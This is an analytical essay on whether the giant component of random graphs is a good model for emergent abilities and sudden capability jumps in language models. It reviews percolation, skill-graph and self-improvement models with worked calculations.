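Freezing and boiling water are the obvious alternatives to the giant component, since most people think of them when they hear "phase transition". Brain Drip's *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, an unsigned course page, introduces emergent abilities with water that warms gradually and suddenly boils at 100 degrees. According to Prospect, even Kauffman compared his button network to freezing water. The comparison is loose, because freezing is discontinuous, while the giant component grows continuously from zero.

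Anderson's essay appears more often. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* credits it with popularising the idea. *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a post on the physicist Ross McKenzie's blog, reports that a survey by Leonardo Berti, Flavio Giorgi and Gjergji Kasneci begins with Anderson and with the physicist John Hopfield's work on neural networks. The post also reports more than 3,600 citations for Wei and colleagues' paper.

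Takeoff, a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI itself, is usually called an "intelligence explosion", so it already has its own image. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. An explosion speeds up through its own output, whereas edges in a random graph arrive at the same rate however large the largest component has become.

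The following table lists what ten texts lead with, including *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, whose random bipartite graph the previous section described.

| Text | Subject | Leads with |
|---|---|---|
| Shrager and colleagues (1987) | memory networks | random graph |
| Cheeseman and colleagues (1991) | hard search problems | random graph |
| Steinhardt (2022) | future AI systems | Anderson; uranium, DNA, water, traffic, specialisation |
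| *More Is Different in Other Domains* (2022) | future AI systems | Anderson; examples from biology, physics, computing and economics |
| Wei and colleagues (2022) | language models | Anderson |
| Stanford HAI | language models | Anderson |
| *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) | language models | random bipartite graph |
| Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) | language models | Anderson and Hopfield |
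| Forethought (2025) | takeoff | explosion |
| Brain Drip | language models | boiling water |

Five of the ten texts rely mainly on Anderson's essay, and three on a random graph. Two of those three date from 1987 and 1991, and the third presents a technical model of how language models learn. The texts by Steinhardt and by Wei and colleagues, which gave the recent debate its vocabulary, do not use the random graph.

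Ten texts are too few to show how often each image occurs in the literature, and a survey may use other images after its opening. The five texts that lead with Anderson are also not independent. Steinhardt wrote two of them, Wei and colleagues adapted his definition, and the Stanford HAI article presents their paper. Still, if the giant component were the standard picture, it should appear in at least one of the most-cited texts. It is fair to call it a standard example of emergence in random graphs, which is close to what Bolognesi claims, but not the standard picture of emergence in AI.

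Writers on emergence also mean things other than sudden change. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that in one sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, because its designers specify only a simple structure and a training algorithm. Using the word for abilities that arrive suddenly and unpredictably is more recent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also describes this as a usage particular to some writers on language models. McKenzie (2025), in a review of emergence across the sciences, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack. He lists discontinuity among many associated features, and notes that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Writers who mean novelty in this sense have no particular reason to use the giant component as their main example.

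### Why the picture appeals

The most common reason people who use the picture give for its appeal is that nothing special has to happen at the threshold to cause the change. The Wolfram demonstration calls the change an abstract phase transition "based solely on connectivity", because it assumes no other properties of the nodes. Prospect makes a similar point about the buttons, where complexity arises just from adding more connections. This appeals to anyone who wants to explain why more of the same might produce something new, without supposing that a missing ingredient was added.

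Prospect's phrase also describes a smooth input, since each thread is like the one before. Scaling a language model seems similar, since developers add parameters, data and computation without adding particular abilities. Wei and colleagues stress that developers do not explicitly include these tasks in training, but they do not compare scale with links, so the parallel is an inference.

The random graph is also attractive because its rule is simple and makes no reference to the whole graph. Cheeseman and his co-authors write that in phase transitions generally, large numbers of local interactions can produce dramatic, coordinated changes that do not depend on the details of those interactions. The random graph is an unusually clear case. A new edge joins two nodes regardless of the size of their components, yet one giant component forms. The rule is not spatially local, however, because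 any two nodes may be linked.

Two further reasons are inferences from how people use the picture. The random graph has an exact solution, so a writer can give the size of the giant component at any average degree, while few people could derive the boiling point of water. It also has a memorable threshold, an average degree of one. Prospect and the Wolfram demonstration both give the threshold in an equivalent form, half as many links as nodes, but neither cites the number as a reason for choosing the example. As the previous section showed, the threshold is one only if the links are placed uniformly at random.

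Readers can also easily try out the picture, either with real buttons, as Prospect suggests, or by adding edges on a screen in the Wolfram demonstration. Both have visible nodes and links. Quillian's networks had nodes and links too, which is how the giant component could enter AI in 1987 as a model and not just as a comparison. A language model has no obvious equivalent, so anyone who applies the theory to one must first decide what the nodes and links are. Applying Anderson's essay requires no such decision, which may be one reason writers on language models turn to it first.

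## What do models of language-model ability built on the giant component assume and predict?

Most models that apply the giant component to AI assume that a language model can combine two pieces of knowledge if a chain of links in its training text joins them. An ability appears when the pieces it needs lie in one giant component. Only one of these models makes a numerical prediction about when an ability appears that its creators tested on trained networks. The prediction held for one ability but not for another.

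The links join words of an artificial language in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They join skills in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) and in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024). *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of concepts whose links never change.

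| Model | Vertices | Edges | What increases | Tests on trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Percolation Model of Emergence* | entities and properties | pairs seen together in training | training data | yes, on a small network |
| Nayak and Varshney | skills | skills whose concepts often share texts | computation | none of the skill graph |
| Liao and colleagues | learned skills | skills that share a text | texts per skill | none |
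| Cai and colleagues | concepts | fixed from the start | training steps | yes, but not of the network of concepts |

### Learning which words go together

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* uses an invented language with two kinds of rule. A grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and a second set of rules determines which words can occur together. The language has 900 entities (nouns) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. In English, "lawyer" would be an entity in the class of humans and "tall" a property of that class. Any property of a class can go with any of its entities, but the training sentences show each entity with only 15 per cent of the 1,800 properties in its class.

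They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to write sentences, to put scrambled sentences in order and to write sentences containing given words. It received 128 new sentences at each iteration. Training went through three phases:

1. After about 100 iterations, the network wrote grammatical sentences.
2. After about 1,000 iterations, its choice of subjects and objects for each verb went from almost always wrong to almost always right. Its performance on the other two tasks improved soon afterwards.
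3. Some thousands of iterations into training, it began to match entities with the right properties. Until then it had been right slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Its score then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, to between 30 and 35 per cent.

The researchers estimate that a network that only memorised pairs would score about 15 per cent after 10,000 iterations. Their formula never gives such a network more than 25 per cent, which is the 10 per cent from guessing plus the 15 per cent of pairs that occur in training. The actual network must therefore have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

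The percolation model concerns these inferences. Its vertices are the entities and properties, and an edge joins an entity to a property once the network has trained on an example containing both. If the examples show that a woman can eat and that a student can eat and jump, a path leads from "woman" through "eat" and "student" to "jump", and the network can infer that a woman can jump. The model assumes that the network can make such an inference for any entity and property joined by a path, however long.

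With |E| entities and |K| properties, the threshold derived earlier for bipartite graphs is √(|E||K|) edges, or about 4,000 here. Dividing the language into classes does not change this figure, because each of the ten classes has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, and so a threshold of about 400 edges. Since the number of edges grows with training, the model predicts that the number of iterations before the third phase starts is proportional to √(|E||K|).

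### What the test supports

The researchers tested the prediction by holding the number of entities constant and varying the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. They divided the iterations by a power of |K| and checked whether the curves turned upwards at the same point. For matching entities with properties, the curves lined up with an exponent of 0.5, as predicted. The number of properties did not affect when the network learned the grammar or the rules for verbs, as one would also expect.

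For unscrambling sentences about properties, the curves lined up with an exponent of about 1.5. With that exponent, going from the smallest to the largest number of properties delays the onset by a factor of 4.2, compared with 1.6 for an exponent of 0.5. The researchers don't explain this result, but they suggest that the network needs extra time to learn the unscrambling procedure, and that this time may depend on the complexity of the language.

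The model predicts proportions successfully, but its absolute timing fits less well. About a quarter of the sentences, or 32 per iteration, describe a property, so 4,000 different pairs have appeared after only about 130 iterations. If an edge formed only after a pair had appeared four times, the graph would reach its threshold after about 7,300 iterations, much closer to the start of the third phase. But the onset would then grow roughly as |K|^0.85, not |K|^0.5, so counting appearances does not reproduce both the exponent and the timing.

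The exponent also depends on how far the network can reason. The researchers note that the match with percolation is exact only if the network can follow paths of any length. If it can pass through at most h other entities, their estimate of how many properties an entity can reach implies that it needs about

(|E||K|)^((h + 1)/(2h + 1))

edges. The exponent is 1 for a network that only memorises, 2/3 if it can pass through one other entity and 3/5 if it can pass through two. It approaches 1/2 only when there is no limit. Over the range of the experiment, an exponent of 0.6 would delay the onset by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.6. The experiment therefore clearly separates 0.5 from 1.5, but it is a weaker test of unlimited paths against short ones.

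The transition in the model is continuous. Above the threshold, the giant component's share of the vertices at first grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The network can infer a pair only if both the entity and the property lie in the giant component, so the share of pairs it can infer is the component's share of entities multiplied by its share of properties. This product grows even more slowly at first. With twice as many edges as the threshold requires, the giant component of a class contains about 96 per cent of its entities and 35 per cent of its properties, so the network could infer about a third of the pairs.

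This gradual start fits poorly with the definition of emergence in the conference version of *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, which requires a discontinuous improvement on several tasks at once as the network learns some regularity in the data. An earlier version required only a nonlinear improvement, which a continuous transition satisfies. The percolation model does not cover the most abrupt change in the experiment, which came in the second phase, when the network learned the rules for verbs.

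The researchers leave it to future work to test whether the same approach can predict when abilities appear in models trained on natural language.

### Skills as an Erdős–Rényi graph

Nayak and Varshney use the random graph itself. In their model, a language model learns concepts from texts, and those concepts enable skills. Skills are arranged in levels, and each skill requires several from the level below. Two skills on the same level are linked if enough pairs of their concepts occur together in training texts and the language model has acquired the prerequisites of both. More computation allows a larger language model and more training text, which raises the probability of a link.

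Nayak and Varshney then assume that skills combine transitively. If the training text combines skill A with skill B and skill B with skill C, the language model can combine A with C. The model can do a task that needs m skills if there is a path between every two of them. Such paths always exist if all m skills lie in the giant component. If the skills are chosen at random, the probability that they all lie there is y^m, where y is the fraction of skills in the giant component when the skill graph has average degree c.

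| Average degree c | Giant fraction y | Two skills | Five skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.6% | 3.1% | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 1.2 | 31.4% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 58.3% | 34% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 88% | 74% | 54% |

At an average degree of c = 1.2, the giant component already contains nearly a third of the skills, but the language model would be expected to solve about three of 1,000 test tasks that each need five skills. Someone judging by the test would therefore place the onset well above the threshold of c = 1. The language model would be expected to solve half the tasks at an average degree of 1.74 if each task needs two skills, 2.35 if it needs five and 2.90 if it needs ten.

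Requiring more skills also flattens the start of the curve. Just above the threshold, at c = 1 + ε, y is about 2ε, so the success rate is about (2ε)^m, which has an initial slope of zero for any m above one. For five skills, the curve is steepest near c = 1.9, where its slope is about 0.55, and the success rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the average degree increases from 1.6 to 4.0, a factor of 2.5. The giant fraction rises from 10 to 90 per cent when the average degree increases by a factor of 2.4. Combining skills therefore delays the rise without making it sharper.

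The curves that Nayak and Varshney plot against computation nevertheless look like steps, and much of this comes from the rule for links. In their numerical example, each level has 1,000 skills, and two skills on the highest level need about 1,100 shared pairs of concepts to be linked. By ordinary statistics, if the expected number of shared pairs rises from 1,000 to 1,200, the probability of a link rises from about 0.1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, and the average degree rises from about 1 to nearly 1,000. The skill graph therefore passes through the whole range of the table while the expected number of shared pairs grows by less than a fifth. Any rule that requires a large count to pass a fixed number has this effect, whether or not the links later form a giant component.

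### Are skills linked independently?

The calculation of y assumes that links are independent, but two features of the model make this doubtful. The first is that one text often teaches several concepts. Nayak and Varshney use an average of six concepts per text in one of their examples, and in a text with six concepts, all 15 pairs appear together. This creates tightly connected groups, which are almost absent from a sparse Erdős–Rényi graph.

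The second concerns prerequisites. In the numerical example, a skill on level 100, the highest, needs about 6.6 skills from level 99. Suppose the language model has 60 per cent of the skills on level 99, which in the formula for the probability of a link means that they are in that level's giant component. Only about 3.4 per cent of the skills on level 100 then have all their prerequisites. Skills without their prerequisites have no links, so the giant component on level 100 cannot be larger than that. But if the training text supports every link, the formula gives an average degree of 1.1 and a giant component with about 22 per cent of the level's skills. The error arises because a missing prerequisite removes all of a skill's links at once, while the formula treats the links as if they disappeared one by one.

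The assumption that skills combine transitively is just as important. It makes a chain of any length as certain in the model as a single link. In a graph of 1,000 skills with an average degree of 1.5, the path between two skills in the giant component typically has more than ten links. If each link worked nine times out of ten, a chain of ten would work about one time in three.

### Smooth curves and plateaus

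Measured accuracy usually rises more smoothly than these steps. Nayak and Varshney explain this by supposing that a benchmark mixes tasks from many levels, each with its own onset. Average accuracy rises in a single smooth curve if most tasks come from levels near the middle, but in three stages separated by plateaus if the tasks come from three separate groups of levels. In their example, the groups contain 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the tasks, so the plateaus lie near 40 and 80 per cent accuracy.

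They conclude that a plateau indicates that language models may gain further abilities as they grow. This follows only if the benchmark still contains tasks from higher levels, which can't be checked because the model provides no way to assign a level to a real task. The mixture of levels can also be chosen to match almost any rising curve, so a smooth rise or a plateau is weak evidence for the skill graph.

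Nayak and Varshney trained no networks, but they do compare one part of their theory with published results. That part describes how a model learns concepts from texts and does not depend on the giant component. It reproduces the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model, that the number of parameters and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as computation increases.

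### Skills that share a text

Liao and colleagues model learning skills separately from learning the links between them. Each text requires a random number of skills, d on average, and there are r training texts per skill. In the simplest case, the learner can acquire a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in that text. It goes through the texts repeatedly until it can learn nothing more. The procedure is mathematically the same as one for repairing damaged messages, in which each recovered symbol can make another recoverable.

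Let s be the share of skills learned at the end. A skill appears in dr texts on average, and in each of them the learner knows all the other skills with probability e^(−d(1 − s)). The skill remains unlearned if no text allows the learner to acquire it, so

1 − s = e^(−dr · e^(−d(1 − s))).

Two learned skills have a link if they appear in the same text. From one learned skill, a search finds dr texts, each with d other skills on average, of which a share s are learned. A giant component of learned skills therefore forms if

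d² r s > 1.

If texts require one skill on average, learning is gradual, and the giant component appears at about 1.5 texts per skill. If they require three or more, the learned share jumps. The following figures come from solving the equations of Liao and colleagues at the jump.

| Skills per text d | Texts per skill r | Skills learned, before and after | Skills in the giant component, before and after |
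|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% → 90% | 41% → 85% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% → 99.7% | 30% → 99% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% → nearly 100% | 23% → nearly 100% |

This is a discontinuity, unlike the transition in the other models, and it occurs whenever d is above e, or about 2.72. Each newly learned skill can make another text useful, and at the critical ratio this sets off a cascade through nearly all the skills. The pruning that produces the 3-core of a random graph is a cascade of the same kind. The giant component jumps too because the learned skills happen to be well connected, but it does not cause the discontinuity.

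Where the leap occurs depends heavily on the learner. If it can acquire two unknown skills from the same text, the critical ratio for four skills per text falls from about 1.5 to about 0.5. Liao and colleagues checked their formula for the giant component by simulating 100 random graphs with 20,000 vertices. The simulations agreed less well with the formula when texts required only one or two skills, because the formula treats skills as learned independently. Liao and colleagues did not compare the theory with a trained network.

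Nayak and Varshney also object that this model increases the number of texts per skill, while Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by comparing smaller and larger language models. Nayak and Varshney's own model avoids this mismatch by tying both language-model size and training text to the amount of computation.

### Similar mathematics without a giant component

A theory that uses a random graph of skills and texts need not predict a sudden transition. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed such a graph in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), and Liao and colleagues built on it. An edge again means that a text requires a skill. According to Nayak and Varshney, Arora and Goyal measure how many of the texts that need a given combination of skills the language model gets wrong. They do not consider whether a path connects two skills. They take the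 overall error rate from the Chinchilla rule, by which larger models make fewer errors.

Emergence then means that, as a language model grows, it can handle combinations of more skills at the same error rate. Nayak and Varshney point out that this definition involves no phase transition and describes slow emergence. Arora and Goyal's theory and the giant-component models both explain why larger language models handle more complex tasks, but only the giant-component models predict a particular size at which this begins.

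Another model, which Liao and colleagues summarise, uses the threshold of the branching process. A language model chooses each next token, a word or part of a word, from M possibilities, and accepts any wrong one with probability ε. Each wrong sequence therefore has Mε wrong continuations on average. If Mε is below one, the expected number of wrong sequences stays bounded. With 50,000 possible tokens, this requires ε to be less than one in 50,000. Larger models are more likely to reach such a low ε because they can memorise more patterns. In this model, ability appears when the process becomes subcritical rather than supercritical, and the analysis needs no giant component.

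### A walk through a fixed network

Cai and colleagues link a sharp change during training to a network of concepts. They represent reasoning as a random walk from a question to an answer on a random graph of 8,000 vertices with five neighbours each. A walk can take at most 200 steps. They train on 10,000 sampled walks at a time, raising the probability of the steps in better-than-average walks.

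Training adds no edges, so the change does not come from a giant component forming. A giant component exists from the start, because a search that arrives at a vertex with five neighbours has four new edges to follow, far above the threshold of one. Even with equal probabilities at every step, a walk would find the answer about 2 per cent of the time. Training concentrates the walks on routes that succeed.

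In the simulation, the share of successful walks rose steeply, and the variation in their length peaked during the rise. For a time, long walks followed a power law, meaning that their frequency fell only slowly with length. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a continuous phase transition, but they describe results from a graph of only one size. Establishing a phase transition requires showing how the change sharpens as the graph grows.

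They also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on a single problem, the addition of two seven-digit numbers in base 7. Its success rate on that problem rose sharply. Around the same time, its success rate on 128 new problems peaked at about 7 per cent, then fell as training continued. The experiment tested whether this peak occurs, but the theory's explanation for it remains an interpretation, because a language model contains no known graph of concepts on which to measure the length of a walk.

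In a second experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters in stages on sums from quantum field theory, stopping each stage near such a transition. Its success rate on a type of sum harder than any in its training rose from 0.9 to 9.5 per cent. Two much larger models, which had not been trained on these sums, reached 1.6 and 1.1 per cent. The training helped, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from stopping near the transition.

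## What does the giant component show about jumps in AI capability, and what does it not show?

The giant component shows that steadily increasing one input can cause an abrupt change, even when nothing else is added. Steady growth in computing power therefore does not guarantee steady growth in AI ability. To conclude that AI ability will jump, one must also assume that it depends on connections in much the same way as the size of the largest component does, and the mathematics cannot show that this is true.

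### A steady input and an abrupt result

One reason to expect gradual progress in AI is that its inputs grow steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute, the computation used to train an AI model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate it doubles about every six months.

The edges of a random graph also arrive steadily. In Spencer's run with a million vertices, adding 50 per cent more edges by the same rule took the largest component from 168 vertices to 309,433. Growth in proportion to the edges would have given about 250.

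*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar argument with nuclear fission. Adding a little more uranium can turn a reaction that would have died out into one that runs away. The page also compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are similar in structure but three or four times smaller. According to the page, developers made language models about a thousand times larger in four years. At that rate, models grow by a factor of three or four in eight to ten months.

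AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the same comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level ability. The review accepts that evolution may have produced a jump in how successful humans were without a jump in intelligence itself. AI Impacts had not seen a convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where the base rate is very low.

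The random graph does not raise that base rate. It refutes the claim that steady inputs always give steady results, because one counterexample is enough for that. It is much weaker evidence that a particular ability will jump, since other quantities in the same graph, such as the number of components and the share of vertices with no edges, pass the threshold smoothly. To predict a jump in an AI ability from the theorem, one needs four further premises:

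1. The ability depends on connections among a large number of pieces.
2. New connections form roughly at random.
3. More compute raises the average number of connections per piece past the threshold.
4. Test scores follow the share of pieces in the largest component.

### What would the vertices and edges be?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the usual analogy, in which vertices are concepts or grammatical regularities and an edge joins two that can be combined. Vertices and edges both have to stand for things that researchers can count.

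The jump is sharp only when the graph has many vertices. In Nayak and Varshney's numerical example, each level has 1,000 skills. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the critical window from λ = −4 to 4 covers average degrees from 0.6 to 1.4. If the average degree doubled every six months, crossing the window would take about seven months. With a million vertices, it would take about three weeks. An ability that rests on a thousand skills would therefore emerge gradually, even if the rest of the analogy held.

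The number of vertices may also grow, because more training text contains new concepts as well as new links between old ones. If concepts and links increased in the same proportion, the average degree would stay the same, and a graph that started below the threshold would never reach it.

The count of vertices also depends on how finely one divides knowledge. A random graph of concepts with an average degree of 0.5 has no giant component. Splitting every concept into ten parts, joined in a chain by nine edges, raises the average degree to 1.85. There is still no giant component, because each component and the whole graph have grown tenfold. The added edges are not random, so the threshold of one no longer applies. Different ways of counting concepts and links in a language model could therefore give average degrees on either side of one for the same knowledge.

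An edge could mean that two concepts occur together in the training text, which researchers can count, or that the model can combine them, which researchers have to test. The two differed in the invented-language experiment in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, where the graph of pairs that had occurred together reached its threshold after about 130 iterations, but the network began to infer unseen pairs only after thousands.

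The links between concepts are probably not independent. Texts stick to a topic, so the concepts in them form clusters. Some concepts also occur far more often than others, and in a network with large enough hubs, the giant component emerges more gradually or has no threshold at all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* distinguishes systems in which many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex structure, such as a fluid, from systems that take in structured knowledge from their environment, such as organisms and language models. In the second kind, adaptation changes each component individually. Training adjusts a language model to reduce its errors, so there is no reason to expect the links it forms to be random.

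Achlioptas processes show that choosing edges instead of drawing them at random can move the threshold. *Symmetric Rule-Based Achlioptas Processes for Random k-SAT* (2025) reports that such choices also shift the thresholds for other properties, including the point at which a graph gains a closed route through every vertex. Until we know how training places the links, we can't use an average degree of one to predict where an ability would appear.

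The fourth premise, which connects the graph to test scores, is also open. If a task needs several skills at once, the score follows a power of the fraction of nodes in the giant component, so it rises later than the component.

### How fast would the jump be?

The theorem describes how the giant component depends on the average degree c, not on time. Using compute to predict when a capability jump will happen requires knowing how c depends on compute.

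Suppose, purely hypothetically, that c is proportional to compute, that compute doubles every six months, and that c reaches one today. Six months ago c was 0.5, and there was no giant component. The giant component will contain 21 per cent of the vertices after one month, 52 per cent after three, 80 per cent after six and 98 per cent after a year.

If c instead grows with the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling adds 0.1, the giant component will contain 18 per cent of the vertices after six months, 31 per cent after a year and 58 per cent after two and a half years. It will reach 80 per cent after five years, with about a thousand times as much compute.

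Two other rules for how c grows with compute follow from the models in the previous section. If edges are proportional to the amount of training text, and developers follow the Chinchilla rule of increasing text and parameters in equal proportion, text grows with the square root of compute, and so does c. In Nayak and Varshney's example, two skills need about 1,100 shared pairs of concepts to be linked. If the number of shared pairs is proportional to compute, a 0.6 per cent increase in compute is enough to raise c from one to two.

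| Hypothetical rule | Compute needed to go from c = 1 to c = 2 | Time, if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Links need 1,100 shared pairs | 0.6 per cent more | under two days |
| c proportional to compute | 2 times as much | six months |
| c proportional to the square root of compute | 4 times as much | one year |
| Each doubling adds 0.1 to c | 1,024 times as much | five years |

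In every row the giant component grows from nothing to 80 per cent of the vertices. The theorem holds in all four cases, so it doesn't determine whether this growth is sudden or takes years. That depends entirely on the third premise.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. If overall ability were the share of nodes in a single giant component, and the average degree c were proportional to compute, nearly all its growth would occur within two doublings of compute. A single giant component is therefore a poor picture of overall ability. Separate abilities could still have separate thresholds, since an average over many of them can rise smoothly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

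### Does a continuous transition support gradualists?

The giant component's share of the vertices grows continuously from zero, so the form of the change supports those who expect gradual progress in AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Paul Christiano, who expects the world to have "merely very powerful" AI before it has incredibly powerful AI. Similarly, a giant component with 80 per cent of the vertices must earlier have had 20 per cent.

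But Christiano also expects a gap of years between the two stages, and the mathematics does not guarantee one. In the hypothetical case where c is proportional to compute, the giant component grows from 21 to 80 per cent of nodes in five months. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts progress without sudden jumps as continuous even if the gap is short. The giant component's growth fits this definition but gives people little time to respond. For anyone who needs to prepare, how c depends on compute matters more than whether the transition is continuous.

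### Does the jump depend on the test?

Another objection is that the way researchers score models creates the apparent jumps. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued this about language models in 2023. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes one of their examples, adding two four-digit numbers. The share of exactly correct answers rises suddenly as models grow, but a score based on how far each answer is from the correct one improves gradually. The post compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

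A random graph also appears to jump if an observer asks only whether the largest component exceeds some fixed share of the nodes. But the transition at average degree c = 1 remains when the observer measures that share on a continuous scale. In a very large graph, the share stays near zero below the threshold and then starts rising with a slope of two, so the curve has a corner that doesn't depend on any cutoff. A change of metric can therefore show that a jump was an artefact of the cutoff, but it cannot show that no threshold exists.

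*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports something like such a corner. It tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the usual score and two continuous ones: the probability given to the correct answer, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three scores began to improve once the model's error in predicting the next word during training fell below a certain level. Until then, models did no better than guessing by the squared error. This is evidence against the idea that jumps come entirely from the choice of metric. It does not favour the giant component in particular, since any ability with a minimum requirement would give a similar curve.

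Windows on Theory instead replies that real tasks often require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time. For such tasks, the strict score is the one that matters to users, and people may not know in advance how to break a task into steps whose progress they can predict.

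Whether extra steps in a task make progress more sudden depends on the axis. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a smooth measure of error, such as the loss per token, falls as a power of scale. For a task with k steps, the chance of success is e^(−k × loss), where the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of getting one step right. For success to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss must fall by a factor of 22, whether the task has ten steps or a hundred. On a logarithmic scale of compute, extra steps therefore delay the rise without making it steeper.

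Some bars are also set by the world, not by researchers. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a forum post, argues that the important question is whether an AI can outwit people, and that the answer could change quickly even if the AI's intelligence rises steadily. Its example is chess, where computers improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A grandmaster who expected to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90 per cent ten years later.

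The example is less sudden than it sounds. On the Elo scale, an expected score of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so falling from 90 per cent to 10 per cent takes a swing of about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years, not ten. Even when the two sides are equal, a year's improvement changes the expected score by only about seven percentage points. The chess program's strength also rises steadily, with nothing corresponding to the point c = 1, and the threshold it crosses is the human opponent's strength.

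Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, who survey the debate, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They ask whether a simpler description of the system can predict its behaviour without the details. The random graph passes this test because its average degree predicts the share of nodes in the giant component, without any information about which edges are present. Researchers would have to find a comparable number for a language model before the giant component could be more than an analogy.

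### Can an observer predict the threshold?

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as ones that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. The giant component's threshold is easy to predict from graphs with an average degree below one, although the giant component is sometimes used as a model of such abilities.

The largest component's share of the vertices stays practically zero until the threshold, so an observer who records only that share has nothing to extrapolate. The mean size of the component containing a random vertex is more useful, because it equals 1/(1 − c) below the threshold. Its reciprocal, 1 − c, falls in a straight line to zero at c = 1.

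Suppose the average degree c is proportional to compute, and an observer finds a mean component size of 2 at 50 units of compute and 5 at 80 units. The reciprocals are 0.5 and 0.2, and the line through them reaches zero at 100 units, where the giant component will appear.

An observer can estimate the threshold from a small sample of the graph. At average degree c = 0.8, the component around a random vertex has a mean size of 5 and a standard deviation of about 10. A sample of 1,000 vertices out of a million is therefore enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.3 and the threshold to within about 2 per cent. This works because the threshold depends on a local quantity, the average number of new neighbours per vertex.

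If Anyone Builds It argues that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how close current systems are to them. This may be true, but the random graph doesn't explain why. In the graph, anyone who can measure the connections can predict the threshold. AI thresholds are hard to predict because researchers have not agreed on what the connections are, let alone counted them. The analogy suggests that with a suitable graph of skills, they could see a transition coming.

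A comparable warning sign for a language model might be the average number of combinations it can manage after learning one new link. In the giant-component picture, this number should grow increasingly fast as the threshold approaches, while scores on tasks that need many skills stay near zero. This is an inference from the random graph, not an established test for language models.

### Chain reactions and self-improving AI

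The number one is also the threshold in arguments that AI could improve itself in a runaway process. Both kinds of argument use the mathematics of branching processes, but c determines how much of a fixed random graph is connected, while the corresponding number in a runaway process determines how fast the process grows.

At an average degree of c = 1.1, the giant component has 17.6 per cent of the vertices, and that share stays the same unless more edges are added. In a chain reaction where each event causes 1.1 others on average, each generation is a tenth larger than the last, with no further change in conditions, until the fuel begins to run out. After 100 generations of this growth, a generation is almost 14,000 times as large as the first.

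Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research that compares the boost better AI gives to further research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above one and fades if it is below one. The growth rate passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, so the crossing may at first be invisible. Even when research is very fast, the growth rate can't exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of a cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a one-year cycle, a small lead would take at least seven years to double.

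Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying process. Large increases in staff or compute can produce rapid progress without such a process. The process may also fall back below the threshold of one as discoveries become harder, whereas adding edges to a graph never shrinks its giant component.

The two theories share one result, that parts below the threshold on their own can exceed it together. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers, and the threshold for networks with several kinds of vertex is found the same way.

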